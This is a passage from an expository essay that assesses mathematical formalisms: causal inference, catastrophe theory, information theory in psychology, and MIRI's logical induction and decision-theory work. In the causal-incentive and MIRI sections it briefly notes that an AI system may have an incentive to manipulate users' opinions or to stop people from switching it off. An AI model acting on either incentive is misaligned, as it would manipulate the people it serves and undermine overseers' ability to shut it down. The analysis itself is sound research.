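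Not all specialists accept this as a complete explanation. The same crossing pattern appears between twins and single babies, and between mothers with and without high blood pressure. *Towards a unified perinatal theory* describes a rival approach that makes the crossing disappear by counting deaths among all fetuses still at risk, not only those born. Research continued in 2025 with *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?*, which examines a version involving pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph shows why "smokers' small babies do better" does not imply "smoking protects small babies", but how much of the real pattern it explains depends on unmeasured causes.

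### Three rules and their limits

With some causal graphs, researchers can estimate an effect even when they cannot adjust for a confounder. Suppose an unmeasured gene affects both smoking and lung cancer, and smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs. If the gene does not affect tar directly, researchers can estimate the effect of smoking on tar, then the effect of tar on cancer (adjusting for smoking), and combine the two. Pearl called this the front-door criterion.

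It follows from three rules, which he published in 1995 and called the do-calculus. In outline, a researcher who checks certain paths in the graph may:

- drop an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome;
- replace "someone set *X* to *x*" with "*X* happened to be *x*", when the back-door paths are blocked;
- drop an action that has no effect on the outcome.

For eleven years nobody knew whether Pearl's three rules were enough. Huang and Valtorta proved that they were in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2006). If the graph and observational data determine an effect, some sequence of the rules will produce a formula for it. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved the same result that year and extended it to effects within subgroups (*Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*). So when the rules cannot produce a formula, a researcher should stop looking for one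 and either get better data or defend a stronger assumption.

The rules are complete for that question but not for every question like it. In November 2026, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash confirmed the earlier results in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* and found a case where the rules are not sufficient. In their example, *X* and *Z* share a hidden common cause, and arrows run from *X* to *W* and from *Z* to *T*. Researchers have data on three pairs of variables (*X* with *Z*, *X* with *T*, and *Z* with *W*) and want to know how *W* and *T* vary together.

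In the simple family of models they use for the proof, correlations multiply along a path, as in Wright's work. The correlation between *W* and *T* is then the correlation of *Z* with *W*, times that of *X* with *T*, divided by that of *X* with *Z*. If *X* and *Z* are uncorrelated, this formula gives zero divided by zero, although the right answer is zero. The data always determine the answer, but the do-calculus produces only formulas that add, subtract, multiply and divide. The three authors proved that no single formula of that kind is right in every case.

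### Checking the answers against experiments

Robert LaLonde carried out the best-known early test in 1986. The National Supported Work programme had given temporary jobs to Americans who had trouble finding work, choosing them at random from a larger group. Comparing them with those not chosen therefore gave a trustworthy estimate of the effect on men's later earnings, about $900 a year. LaLonde replaced the randomised control group with men from national surveys and tried to recover that estimate with the statistical corrections economists used at the time.

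The survey men were much better off before the programme, so the crudest comparison made it seem to reduce earnings by more than $15,000. Corrections for this difference gave estimates that varied widely with the comparison group and the method, and LaLonde concluded that such studies were not credible. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) reviewed four decades of further work on his question. It concluded that methods without randomisation sometimes reproduce the experimental result, and that researchers now have better tools for judging when they will.

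RCT-DUPLICATE, a larger test in medicine, tried to reproduce the results of 32 randomised drug trials using three databases of American insurance claims. For each trial, the team looked for patients in the records who would have qualified and compared those who had started one treatment with those who had started the other. The correlation between the trial results and the results from the claims data was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the team could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16, though the team made that division after seeing the results.

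These conditions were favourable because, according to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, the project chose trials whose treatments and outcomes the claims data could measure. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 such comparisons from 49 studies and found a correlation of only 0.58, which rose to 0.83 for the 62 closest imitations. On average the imitations were neither too favourable nor too unfavourable to the treatments, so the errors mostly cancelled out across studies, but that doesn't help someone who has to rely on a single study. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* examined 29 earlier reviews and also found little average difference from trials, but extreme differences in 43% of the comparisons.

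A bad estimate in these comparisons doesn't refute the definition of *Y*(1) or of *do*(*X* = *x*), because the theories behind them guarantee a right answer only if their assumptions are true. LaLonde tested the regression and selection models of the 1980s, and later researchers used his data to test methods from the potential-outcomes tradition. RCT-DUPLICATE tested "target trial emulation", which belongs to the same tradition. In both cases the main question was whether the researchers had measured everything that mattered. An error could come from something they hadn't measured or from poor data. For instance, insurance claims don't show drugs that patients start in hospital.

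Both tests used ordinary adjustment, which is the same calculation in either notation. So they provide hardly any evidence about the more distinctive parts of Pearl's theory, such as the front-door criterion.

### Whether to adjust for everything

Researchers in Rubin's tradition usually advise adjusting for every relevant variable that was fixed before treatment. Pearl objected that this can create a bias where there was none. His example is a study of smoking and lung cancer that records whether people wear seat belts. Suppose attitudes to social norms affect both smoking and seat-belt use, and attitudes to health and safety affect both seat-belt use and cancer. Seat-belt use is then a collider, and adjusting for it opens a previously closed path between smoking and cancer. The problem is called M-bias because the graph is shaped like the letter M.

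Everyone accepts the mathematics, but people disagree about how often it matters. Imbens found it very implausible that attitudes to health would affect seat-belt use but not smoking. If they affect both, the estimate is biased whether or not the researcher adjusts for seat-belt use, and the researcher has to choose the smaller bias.

Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, compared M-bias with ordinary confounding bias in linear models and found that M-bias tends to be smaller, so adjusting is generally better. M-bias arises through a path of four arrows, and ordinary confounding through a path of only two. If each arrow has a path coefficient of 0.3, the biases are roughly 0.3⁴ = 0.008 and 0.3² = 0.09. Rubin's advice to adjust therefore seems a good default, though Pearl was right that it has exceptions.

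### Imbens's doubts about graphs

Imbens first circulated his comparison in 2019 and revised it in March 2020. He agreed that graphs are a clear way to present assumptions. But he thought that economists had good reasons for mostly doing without them:

- Much economic knowledge concerns the direction of a response, for example that a subsidy never makes anyone *less* likely to enrol. Graphs do not naturally represent this, and Imbens's own best-known result depends on it.
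- Prices and quantities determine each other in a market, and a graph without loops has trouble with that.
- The hard part of research is defending the arrows that one leaves out. Once the graph is settled, the rest is comparatively easy.
- Books about graphs use toy examples. In the front-door example, the statistician David Freedman objected that the gene might affect tar, that smoking might cause cancer in other ways, and that nobody can measure tar accurately in living people. Pearl replied that he was no cancer specialist and had no quarrel with the criticism.

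Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, replied that his framework contains potential outcomes, so it can state any assumption Imbens can, in the same symbols. This is true of the equations behind the graph, but the graph itself still leaves out the assumption at issue. Pearl's own popular book also describes instrumental variables, the method Imbens had in mind, as going beyond the do-calculus. Pearl conceded that there was "much truth" in the complaint about the lack of real examples, but he blamed economists for discouraging one another from using graphs.

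Pearl and Imbens also disagreed about what counts as a cause. Pearl allows *do*(obesity = *x*), an imaginary change in weight that leaves everything else alone. Imbens could not see what this means if losing weight through diet, exercise or surgery has different effects. I think Imbens has the stronger argument, at least when the aim is to choose a policy. The notation is exact, but a person can write it without having settled which change they mean.

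Practice has followed the same division. Imbens wrote in 2010 that graphs had had "virtually no impact on practice in economics" (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Imbens on Campbell and Rubin*). Epidemiologists adopted them much more readily. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2021) found 234 health studies from 1999 to 2017 that reported using them, though only about half stated which variables the graph implied they should adjust for.

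Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from four top journals. In 54% of cases, the researchers had not made the adjustment their own graph called for. Some lacked the data, and others adjusted for extra variables. Only three graphs showed a collider, the feature people are most likely to miss without a graph. Medical researchers do reuse the formalism, but many in this sample may have drawn a graph without letting it change their analysis.

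### Causal models of AI agents

AI researchers have used Pearl's graphs to work out what an AI system has a reason to influence, although he did not design them for that purpose. In a 2021 paper on agent incentives, Tom Everitt and colleagues added two kinds of variable to a causal graph, one for the system's decision and one for its payoff. When there is only one decision, a system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to that variable and on to the payoff.

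One of their examples is a system that chooses which posts to show people and earns a reward for each click. Posts affect people's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system can gain by changing opinions. Suppose the designers instead reward it for the clicks that a model predicts from people's *original* opinions. This removes the arrow from changed opinions to the reward, and so removes the incentive to change them. As in economics, the conclusion depends on the graph being correct, and a missing arrow would hide an incentive.

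Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a more general result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They represented changes in conditions as interventions on an agent's environment, and showed that any agent that keeps making good decisions under a large enough range of these changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

The proof works by recovering the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent bets on whether the grass will be wet. With probability *q* someone turns on the sprinkler, which wets the grass with probability *p* that the observer doesn't know. Otherwise someone keeps the grass dry. The agent knows *q*, and a bet on "wet" wins with probability *qp*. A good agent therefore switches from "dry" to "wet" when *qp* passes one half. If it switches at *q* = 0.625, then *p* must be 0.8. With enough bets of this kind, the observer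 can work out the whole graph and its probabilities.

So if the training data leave the causal structure undetermined, no training method can guarantee an agent that copes with all of these changes. "Learned a causal model" here means only that an outsider could reconstruct one from the agent's behaviour. The theorem does not imply that anyone would find an explicit model by looking inside the agent.

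It also applies only to agents that are good at a wide range of tasks. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proved a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals. The paper also proved that an agent whose only goal is immediate reward can behave optimally without learning how its actions change the world.

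## Formalisms that spread and faded, and the tests that separate them from successes

Computability, information theory, game theory and causal inference are famous because they worked, so they are a biased sample of formalisms. All four have exact definitions and many correct theorems, but so do many formalisms that people have stopped using. A feature of the successes helps us judge a new formalism only if the failures lacked it.

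Failures are harder to study because most leave little behind, but three left enough of a record to compare. Catastrophe theory became famous in the 1970s and soon lost its reputation. Psychologists took up Shannon's information theory in the 1950s and later mostly dropped it. Shannon published another theory of information in 1953, which hardly anyone used.

### Catastrophe theory

The French mathematician René Thom wanted to describe how gradual causes produce sudden changes. Imagine a system whose state *x* settles wherever some quantity *V*, such as energy, is at a local minimum. Two "control factors", *a* and *b*, change slowly from outside. In the case that Thom called the cusp,

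*V* = ¼*x*⁴ − ½*bx*² − *ax*,

and the system rests where the slope of *V* is zero, so that *x*³ − *bx* − *a* = 0.

When *b* is negative, there is one resting state for each *a*, and *x* changes smoothly. When *b* = 3, there are two stable states for any *a* between −2 and 2, with an unstable one between them. If *a* starts at −3 and slowly rises, the system stays in the lower state until *a* reaches 2. That state then disappears, and *x* jumps from −1 to 2. If *a* falls again, the system stays in the upper state until *a* reaches −2, and *x* jumps from 1 to −2. The jumps up and down happen at different values of *a*, an effect known as hysteresis.

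Thom's theorem covers systems of this kind with at most four control factors, except for cases that a tiny disturbance would remove. It implies that, near a point where stable states appear or vanish, the system must have one of seven standard forms, up to a smooth change of variables. With two control factors, the only possibilities are the cusp and a simpler form called the fold.

The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman applied the theory much more widely. His 1976 *Scientific American* article, *Catastrophe Theory*, starts with a model of a dog's behavior in which the control factors are rage and fear. A dog that feels both strongly will attack or flee but rarely do anything in between. If an enraged dog becomes steadily more frightened, it keeps attacking for a while and then suddenly runs. Zeeman proposed similar models of stock-market crashes, wars, self-pity and anorexia.

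Zeeman also described a machine that readers could build from a cardboard disc and two rubber bands. Slowly moving the end of one band makes the disc swing round abruptly. The theory explains this jump because the disc settles where the bands store the least energy. He admitted that he had no such explanation for the dog, and called that model "phenomenological". He suggested that stable states of the brain might correspond to the energy minimum. But brains also have rhythms, and Thom's theorem covers only jumps between states of rest.

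Some claims for catastrophe theory went well beyond such caveats. A 1977 notice for one of Zeeman's lectures called it the most important development in mathematics since calculus, according to Stephen Smale's 1978 review of Zeeman's papers, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Catastrophe Theory Quotes*.

The mathematicians Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler were the best-known critics. Their 1978 paper, *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, examined a model of war by Zeeman and Carlos Isnard. They objected that the model used no deep mathematics and that its catastrophes only restated the fact that sudden changes happen. They also considered its hypotheses ambiguous or far-fetched, and thought simpler tools would do better.

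Zeeman's own account of the war model supports the first objection. The model's control factors are the threat a nation faces and the cost of fighting, and where both are high, opinion splits between attack and surrender. If a party of compromise also appears, the modeller can switch to the "butterfly", a form that has two more control factors and allows a third stable state. The theory can therefore describe a country with or without a compromise party, and neither outcome counts against it.

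The economist J. Barkley Rosser thinks the critics were right about much of this but that the backlash went too far. In *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (2003), he describes Zeeman's model of a 1972 riot at Gartree Prison, which used "alienation" and "tension" as control factors and measured tension by adding together sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. Rosser accepts most of the criticism of this model. He also accepts that Thom's theorem does not apply to many economic systems, because they do not minimise any function. In the theory's defence, he cites a fold model of trout in the Great Lakes, which Carl Walters used in 1986 to study how to maximise catches without collapsing the population.

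Rosser also mentions that most applications in economics used only the fold and the cusp, both of which Hassler Whitney had described in 1955. This seems more damaging than Rosser allows, because it means that Thom's more general classification added little, even to the good applications.

Thom came to agree with much of the criticism. In *To Predict is not to Explain* (2010), a translation of interviews first published in 1991, he called the rewards in applied science "meager" and said that the theory gave no quantitative predictions. He still defended it as a way of understanding. A man who climbs onto his roof to watch a flood rise, he said, understands his situation but can't do anything about it. According to Solving for Pattern's *On René Thom, attractors, and metaphors* (2014), Thom took the charge that he offered "only a metaphor" as a compliment. The man on the roof can at least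 find out if he is wrong about the water, whereas it is much harder to say what would have shown that the war model was wrong.

### Information theory in psychology

Psychologists began with better evidence. In 1952 William Hick asked people to press the matching key as soon as one of up to ten lamps lit up. Each doubling of the number of lamps added about the same amount to their response time, as if the brain handled information at a fixed number of bits per second. In 1953 Ray Hyman extended this rule, now known as Hick's law. He reported that average response times rose linearly with Shannon's entropy, whether he changed the number of lamps, how often each one lit up, or the order in which they tended to follow one another.

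George Miller's 1956 paper on "the magical number seven" applied the same measure to judgement and memory. People could reliably identify only about six different pitches, a capacity of roughly 2.5 bits. In memory tests, they could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry 9 bits in total, but also about five words drawn from a list of 1,000, which carry about 10 bits each, or 50 in total. Miller concluded that memory is limited by the number of familiar units, or "chunks", regardless of how many bits each contains.

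Two experiments in 1959 found exceptions to Hick's law. J. A. Leonard signalled each choice by vibrating the fingertip that had to respond, and found that people were about as quick with eight choices as with two. G. H. Mowbray and M. V. Rhoades found that very long practice removed the difference between two choices and four. So a person's rate in bits per second varied with the task and with practice, and Shannon's theory gave no way to calculate it for a new task. Donald Laming, who had developed the idea furthest in a 1968 book, later wrote that it did not work.

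In 2003 Duncan Luce, who co-wrote *Games and Decisions*, offered an explanation for why information theory faded in psychology. The possible messages in Shannon's theory have no structure, so swapping any two leaves the entropy unchanged, but the things people see and hear are not interchangeable. Three equally likely tones have an entropy of 1.58 bits whether they are at 200, 1,000 and 5,000 hertz or at 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 hertz, but only the first set is easy to tell apart. Luce also endorsed Laming's point that channel capacity is about long strings of signals that the sender encodes together, whereas people in psychology experiments respond to one signal at a time.

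Xiong and Proctor (2018) give a much more favourable verdict in *Information Processing*, crediting cybernetics and information theory with a "profound influence" on psychology. This is compatible with Luce's account, because psychologists still describe the mind as an information processor with limited capacity but seldom use Shannon's theorems to do so. John Pierce complained about this in 1961, when he wrote that he had found much of the work to be "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas" (reprinted in Mind Hacks' *information theory and psychology*, 2016).

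Even the logarithm in these studies is weaker evidence for Shannon's theory than it seems. *Statistical Information and Uncertainty* points out that psychologists wanted a function of probability that is additive over independent events. Such a function has to be a logarithm, whether or not anything in the brain resembles a communication channel. Some researchers still think Luce closed the question too early. A January 2024 talk at the University of California, Irvine, *Whatever Happened to Information Theory in Psychology?*, set out to revisit his argument.

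### Shannon's lattice theory

Entropy measures how much information there is, but not what it is about. A coin toss and the colour of a playing card both carry one bit. In a three-page paper of 1953, Shannon tried to define the information itself. He treated two variables as the same "information element" if each determines the other, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do. One element includes another if the first determines the second. With this ordering, the elements form a lattice, which means that any two have a smallest element that includes both and a largest that both include.

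For example, suppose one person knows the suit of a card, and another knows its colour and whether it is a face card. Their joint information is the suit and whether it is a face card, while their common information is the colour, which is one bit.

Shannon hoped to use his lattice theory of information for networks with several senders and receivers. Riess reports in *Lattice Theory of Information* that, as far as he knows, using it to design codes for networks is still an open problem. *La véritable (et méconnue) théorie de l'information de Shannon* calls the theory's continued obscurity surprising and considers which of the theory's features might explain it.

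One likely reason is that a little noise can eliminate common information. If the second person gets the colour wrong 1% of the time, there is no longer any fact that both people can be certain of from their own observations. The common information falls from one bit to zero, although the mutual information is still 0.92 bits. Common information is therefore a poor measure for noisy communication, which was Shannon's main subject. The paper also had no counterpart to his earlier theorem on channel capacity, so engineers could not do much with its definitions.

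The definition was not arbitrary, though. Robert Aumann used the same construction in 1976 to define common knowledge, which is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) connects Aumann's idea with recent attempts to separate information that several sources share from information that only one has. The lattice was a sound idea, but nobody turned it into a useful theory for at least two decades.

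### The five tests in working form

A formalism passes the **reuse** test when other people use one of its theorems or constructions to reach a conclusion outside its original purpose. It fails if they borrow only the words. One check is to restate the argument in ordinary language. If the conclusion still follows, the argument didn't need the formalism. John Kelly's betting rule needs Shannon's mathematics, but no one needs Thom's mathematics to say that a nation under pressure may suddenly go to war.

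Counting papers is therefore an easy way to get this test wrong. Catastrophe theory attracted plenty of interest, including from the US Office of Naval Research, for which Johnson and Lacher's *Catastrophe Theory* reviewed potential applications. Nash's paper, by contrast, interested few economists at first. Real reuse also came slowly for the successes. Kelly's rule came 8 years after Shannon's paper. Computability was 11 years old when Emil Post and Andrey Markov independently used it in 1947 to prove an old problem in algebra unsolvable. Biologists began using equilibrium 23 years after Nash defined it, and AI researchers applied Pearl's graphs to incentives after 26 years.

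**Problem dissolution** requires the formalism to identify the mistaken step that made a puzzle puzzling, as causal graphs do for Simpson's paradox. Formalisms that only seem to do this usually redescribe the puzzle. Zeeman conceded that his model of the dog had not explained why it behaves as it does, but had "recast" the question more abstractly. This test can give an early result, since Shannon, Turing and von Neumann each dissolved a puzzle in their first papers on the subject.

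**Predictive payoff.** A formalism must let someone work out in advance a result that could have turned out differently. Choosing the variables or the type of catastrophe after seeing the data only fits the data. Hyman's result was more than a fit, since a line fitted to equally likely lamps could have failed for unequal ones. It still did not survive a change of task, so a prediction should also hold under conditions unlike those that suggested it. The payoff can take decades. Engineers took 45 years to get close to the performance that Shannon had proved possible, and good tests of minimax on professional athletes came more than 70 years after von Neumann's theorem.

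**Convergence.** Independent starting points should lead to the same definition of the concept in dispute. It is easy to mistake support for a neighbouring concept for support for this one. Thom's theorem derives seven forms from a short list of assumptions, but it gives no reason to think that aggression in dogs satisfies those assumptions. Shannon's argument for entropy does not show that entropy measures the load on a person's memory. Convergence took about two years for computability and, if one counts the definition of complexity by program length, nearly two decades for information theory.

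**Limit result.** A theorem has to rule out something people were trying to do, and they have to stop trying. It is easy to prove that something nobody wanted is impossible, or to prove a limit under conditions the real problem does not meet. Thom's theorem excludes an eighth form, but nobody in psychology or economics had been looking for one. Computability and information theory had important limit results from the start, and causal inference had one after 11 years. Game theory produced a good example in 1983, 33 years after Nash's paper. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, in general, no voluntary trading rules can ensure that a buyer and a seller with private valuations trade exactly when both could gain, unless an outsider subsidises them.

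### Which tests separate the cases

The scores below are judgements, and "partly" covers weak, late or disputed passes.

| | Reuse | Problem dissolution | Predictive payoff | Convergence | Limit result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information theory in engineering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Game theory | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
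| Causal inference | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophe theory | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Information theory in psychology | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Shannon's lattice theory | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Computability passes on prediction because the Church–Turing thesis implies that nobody will find a calculable function that machines cannot compute, and nobody has. Catastrophe theory partly passes because hysteresis is a real prediction. For instance, Zeeman inferred that a fish chasing an intruder should give up farther from its nest than where a fleeing fish turns to fight. The theory also partly passes on dissolution because the fold corrects the assumption that gradual causes have gradual effects, though engineers already knew from buckling beams that the effects can be sudden.

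Every success in the table scores higher than every failure on reuse, problem dissolution and limit results. For reuse this is nearly circular, since people call a formalism successful largely because others use it. Reuse also helps only in hindsight. Problem dissolution and limit results are more useful for judging a new formalism because both can appear in the first paper. A missing limit result should count for little, though, because a reader in 1957 who gave it much weight would have judged game theory too harshly. Prediction separates successes from failures less cleanly, since information theory in psychology had a more impressive early experiment than game theory did. Convergence alone separates them least well, since Shannon's lattice theory passes that test more clearly than game theory does.

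Seven cases cannot prove much about these tests. Suppose a worthless test passes four of the seven formalisms at random. There are 35 ways to choose four from seven, so it has a 1 in 35 chance of picking exactly the four successes. With five such tests, the chance that at least one does so is about 13%. The actual evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the outcomes were known before anyone assigned the scores. Two of the three failures also come from Shannon's work, and the failures are not a representative sample. Catastrophe theory is remembered because it was famous, and the lattice theory because Shannon wrote it. A typical failed formalism had neither fame nor a famous author, and may have failed in some other way.

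### Whether a general test can exist

A sceptic can argue that success depends on the subject and that no general test exists. Shannon's theory is the best evidence for this, because the same definitions and theorems succeeded in engineering but fell out of use in psychology. Catastrophe theory also works for beams and for the bright curves of light in a coffee cup, where physical laws provide a function to minimise or maximise. But physics often also makes the theory unnecessary. Thom remarked that once scientists had equations for the squid's nerve impulse, they no longer needed the catastrophe model.

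The work of the philosopher Imre Lakatos gives the sceptic some further support. Chua's *Degeneration and Entropy* draws two warning signs from it: people extend a concept to new cases without solving any problem that mattered, or they introduce a definition without explaining what problem led to it. These signs fit much of catastrophe theory. But Chua accepts that it is often unclear which extensions are trivial, and that people may be able to recognise a degenerating concept only in retrospect. Lakatos doubted that good taste would be enough to protect mathematics.

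A formalism can only be judged against the subject it is supposed to clarify, as the sceptic says, which is why information theory has two rows in the table. But that judgement need not take decades. A psychologist in 1955 could have asked which of Shannon's theorems the new work relied on, and whether an experiment with single, dissimilar signals met that theorem's conditions. A reader of Zeeman at the time could have asked what quantity the dog was minimising. These questions would not have guaranteed the right verdict, but the answers would have been discouraging.

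## Logical induction, decision theory and corrigibility, 2014–2026

MIRI tried to do for artificial agents what Turing had done for calculation. It began focusing on agent foundations in 2013 and published a research agenda in 2014. Its researchers believed that nobody could describe a safe and highly capable AI system, even assuming unlimited computing power, because some of the necessary concepts did not exist yet.

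Much of the work concerned three puzzles. An AI system often has to guess mathematical facts it has no time to work out, such as what a long program will output, but standard probability theory does not allow such guesses. Other agents may be able to predict the system's choices by studying its code, and the standard theories of rational choice disagree about what it should then do. Finally, a system that pursues a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Outside reviewers assessed part of this work in 2016, but most of the evidence about it is more recent.

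### Beliefs about unproved mathematics

The laws of probability allow uncertainty about a coin that has landed out of sight, but not about arithmetic. They require that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. Anyone with enough time can prove this, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who obeyed the laws would have to be as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation.

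*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard that a reasoner with limited time can meet. It describes a market with a share for every sentence in a formal language of mathematics. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true, and its price on day *n* is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day. Each day, a slow but reliable process publishes a few more theorems.

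A trader is a rule that turns the prices so far into orders to buy and sell. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. On each day, the trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" that the theorems published so far allow. The trader exploits the market if, across all days, these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

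For example, let the sentence for day *n* be "digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7". Nobody knows a quick way to find such digits, and as far as anyone can tell a tenth of them are sevens. If the market kept pricing each day's sentence at 15 cents, a trader could sell a share each time, collecting 15 cents and owing a dollar about one time in ten, for an average gain of 5 cents. To limit its risk, it would wait for the earlier digits to be calculated before betting again. Its profit would still grow without limit, so a logical inductor cannot keep charging 15 cents. If the price stayed at 4 cents, a trader would buy instead. The price on day *n* of that day's sentence must therefore approach 10 cents as *n* grows. Each sentence's price moves to $1 or zero once its digit is known.

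This result assumes that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out days on which sevens are unusually common or rare. Nobody has proved this about π. The same reasoning applies to many kinds of patterns. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the shorter conference version, argues that if a quick method can identify a pattern in logic and the prices never come to reflect it, a trader can use the method to exploit the market.

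The five researchers also showed how to compute such prices:

1. List all the efficiently computable traders.
2. Limit how much each can lose, and combine them into one firm, giving traders further down the list less and less weight. The firm's total possible loss is then finite, and if any single trader could exploit the market, so could the firm.
3. Each day, search for prices at which the firm's orders would gain at most a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true. These amounts shrink so fast that their sum is finite, so the firm never exploits the market, and neither does any trader in it.

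The third step could fail because of sentences such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, the market could not settle at any price. Garrabrant and his co-authors therefore required each order to change continuously with the prices. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then neither buy nor sell at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

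### How far logical induction has gone

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that people had wanted from such a theory. They designed their criterion to meet two of them: the probabilities are computable, and no efficient trader can exploit them. They then proved that ten more follow. Having the consequences people wanted is the second kind of evidence that Lipton accepted for a definition. It is weaker evidence than the convergence of different definitions of computability, because many different sequences of prices meet the criterion, and on any given day they may disagree about almost everything.

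They also reported that no computable method can both become certain of a general rule after seeing all its instances confirmed and have beliefs that are logically consistent in the limit. They therefore gave up the first property.

The theory does badly on predictive payoff. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and no computable rule can predict how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of a provable sentence. With such a rule, one could determine whether any given sentence is provable, roughly by waiting that long and checking the price, but no method can do this for every sentence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), co-written by Andrew Critch, one of the five, points out that the theory also puts no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task requires.

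The best example of later use is *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which extends logical induction from beliefs to choices. Its agent faces a long series of decisions and holds an auction before each one. The bidders are hypotheses, and each recommends an option and promises a reward. The highest bidder determines the choice, pays the amount it promised and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but each gets a small allowance so that the agent can test it again.

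One example is a choice between two options. The first pays ½. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this situation, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew all the consequences of its own code could not settle on either option. If it knew that it would take the first, the second would be worth more, so it should switch. But if it knew that it would switch, the second would be worth nothing. The auction agent learns to take the ½, because any hypothesis that wins the auction by predicting more than ½ from the second option receives nothing and loses money.

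This dissolves the puzzle by identifying a mistaken assumption, that a rational agent must know what every option is worth, including the ones it will not take. It is only partial evidence of reuse. The three researchers adapted the method of letting rules bet within a budget, but they did not need any theorem from the 2016 paper, and Demski worked at MIRI. They also noted that logical induction cannot be applied more directly, by having an agent choose the action that has the highest expected value according to a logical inductor, because nothing corrects a bad estimate for an action the agent never takes.

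### Newcomb's problem

Since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, philosophers have argued about agents whose choices others can predict. In the problem, you may take both a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, or only the opaque box. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and has left it empty otherwise.

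Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected payoff, conditional on taking it. People who take only the opaque box get an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and people who take both get an average of $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. The predictor has already left, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque one contains, so it recommends taking both.

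The evidential answer looks better here but worse in another standard case, where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Evidential decision theory recommends against smoking, because wanting to smoke and doing so would be evidence of the lesion. Causal decision theory recommends smoking, because abstaining cannot remove the lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a theory under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. The predictor has a model of the agent, so she is in effect computing the same function, much as two calculators give the same answer to the same sum. If the function's output were different, her prediction would be too.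 The lesion does not compute the function, so the agent can ignore the correlation between smoking and cancer.

The theory also recommends cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. In the paper's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. The copy runs the same function, so the players either both cooperate or both defect.

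Yudkowsky and Soares made progress on an old puzzle by giving a reason to treat the predictor's correlation with the agent in Newcomb's problem differently from the lesion's in the smoking lesion problem. Both correlations count in evidential decision theory, and neither counts in causal decision theory.

### If the function had given a different output

Their reason depends on a question that nobody knows how to answer in general. Suppose an agent's program outputs "one box" in Newcomb's problem. That is a mathematical fact, like 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336. To compare its options, the agent has to consider what would follow if the program output "two boxes", which contradicts that fact. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including that the agent would receive a billion dollars.

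Pearl's do-operator defines what it means to change one variable and leave the rest alone. Yudkowsky and Soares applied it to a graph in which one of the variables is the function's output, but no accepted rule determines which mathematical facts in such a graph depend on which others. For example, if 6,288 + 1,048 were 7,337, it is unclear whether 6,288 + 1,049 would be 7,338 or still 7,337. The intended graph is obvious in Newcomb's problem, which makes the lack of a rule easy to overlook, but it is much less obvious when an AI system faces another system with similar training and different code.

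Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical induction might help. In 1993 a mathematician could reason sensibly about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, because nobody had yet proved it. A logical inductor must likewise have some beliefs about such a possibility until a proof rules it out. Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee that those beliefs would be reasonable, and listed this as an open problem.

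Seven years later, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, decision theorists had still produced no formal account of the probabilities such problems require. Their agents learn to take one box because it pays more when they try it, so they never need to work out what the other choice would have paid. This works only for agents that face similar choices many times, so it offers little guidance on a single unfamiliar decision.

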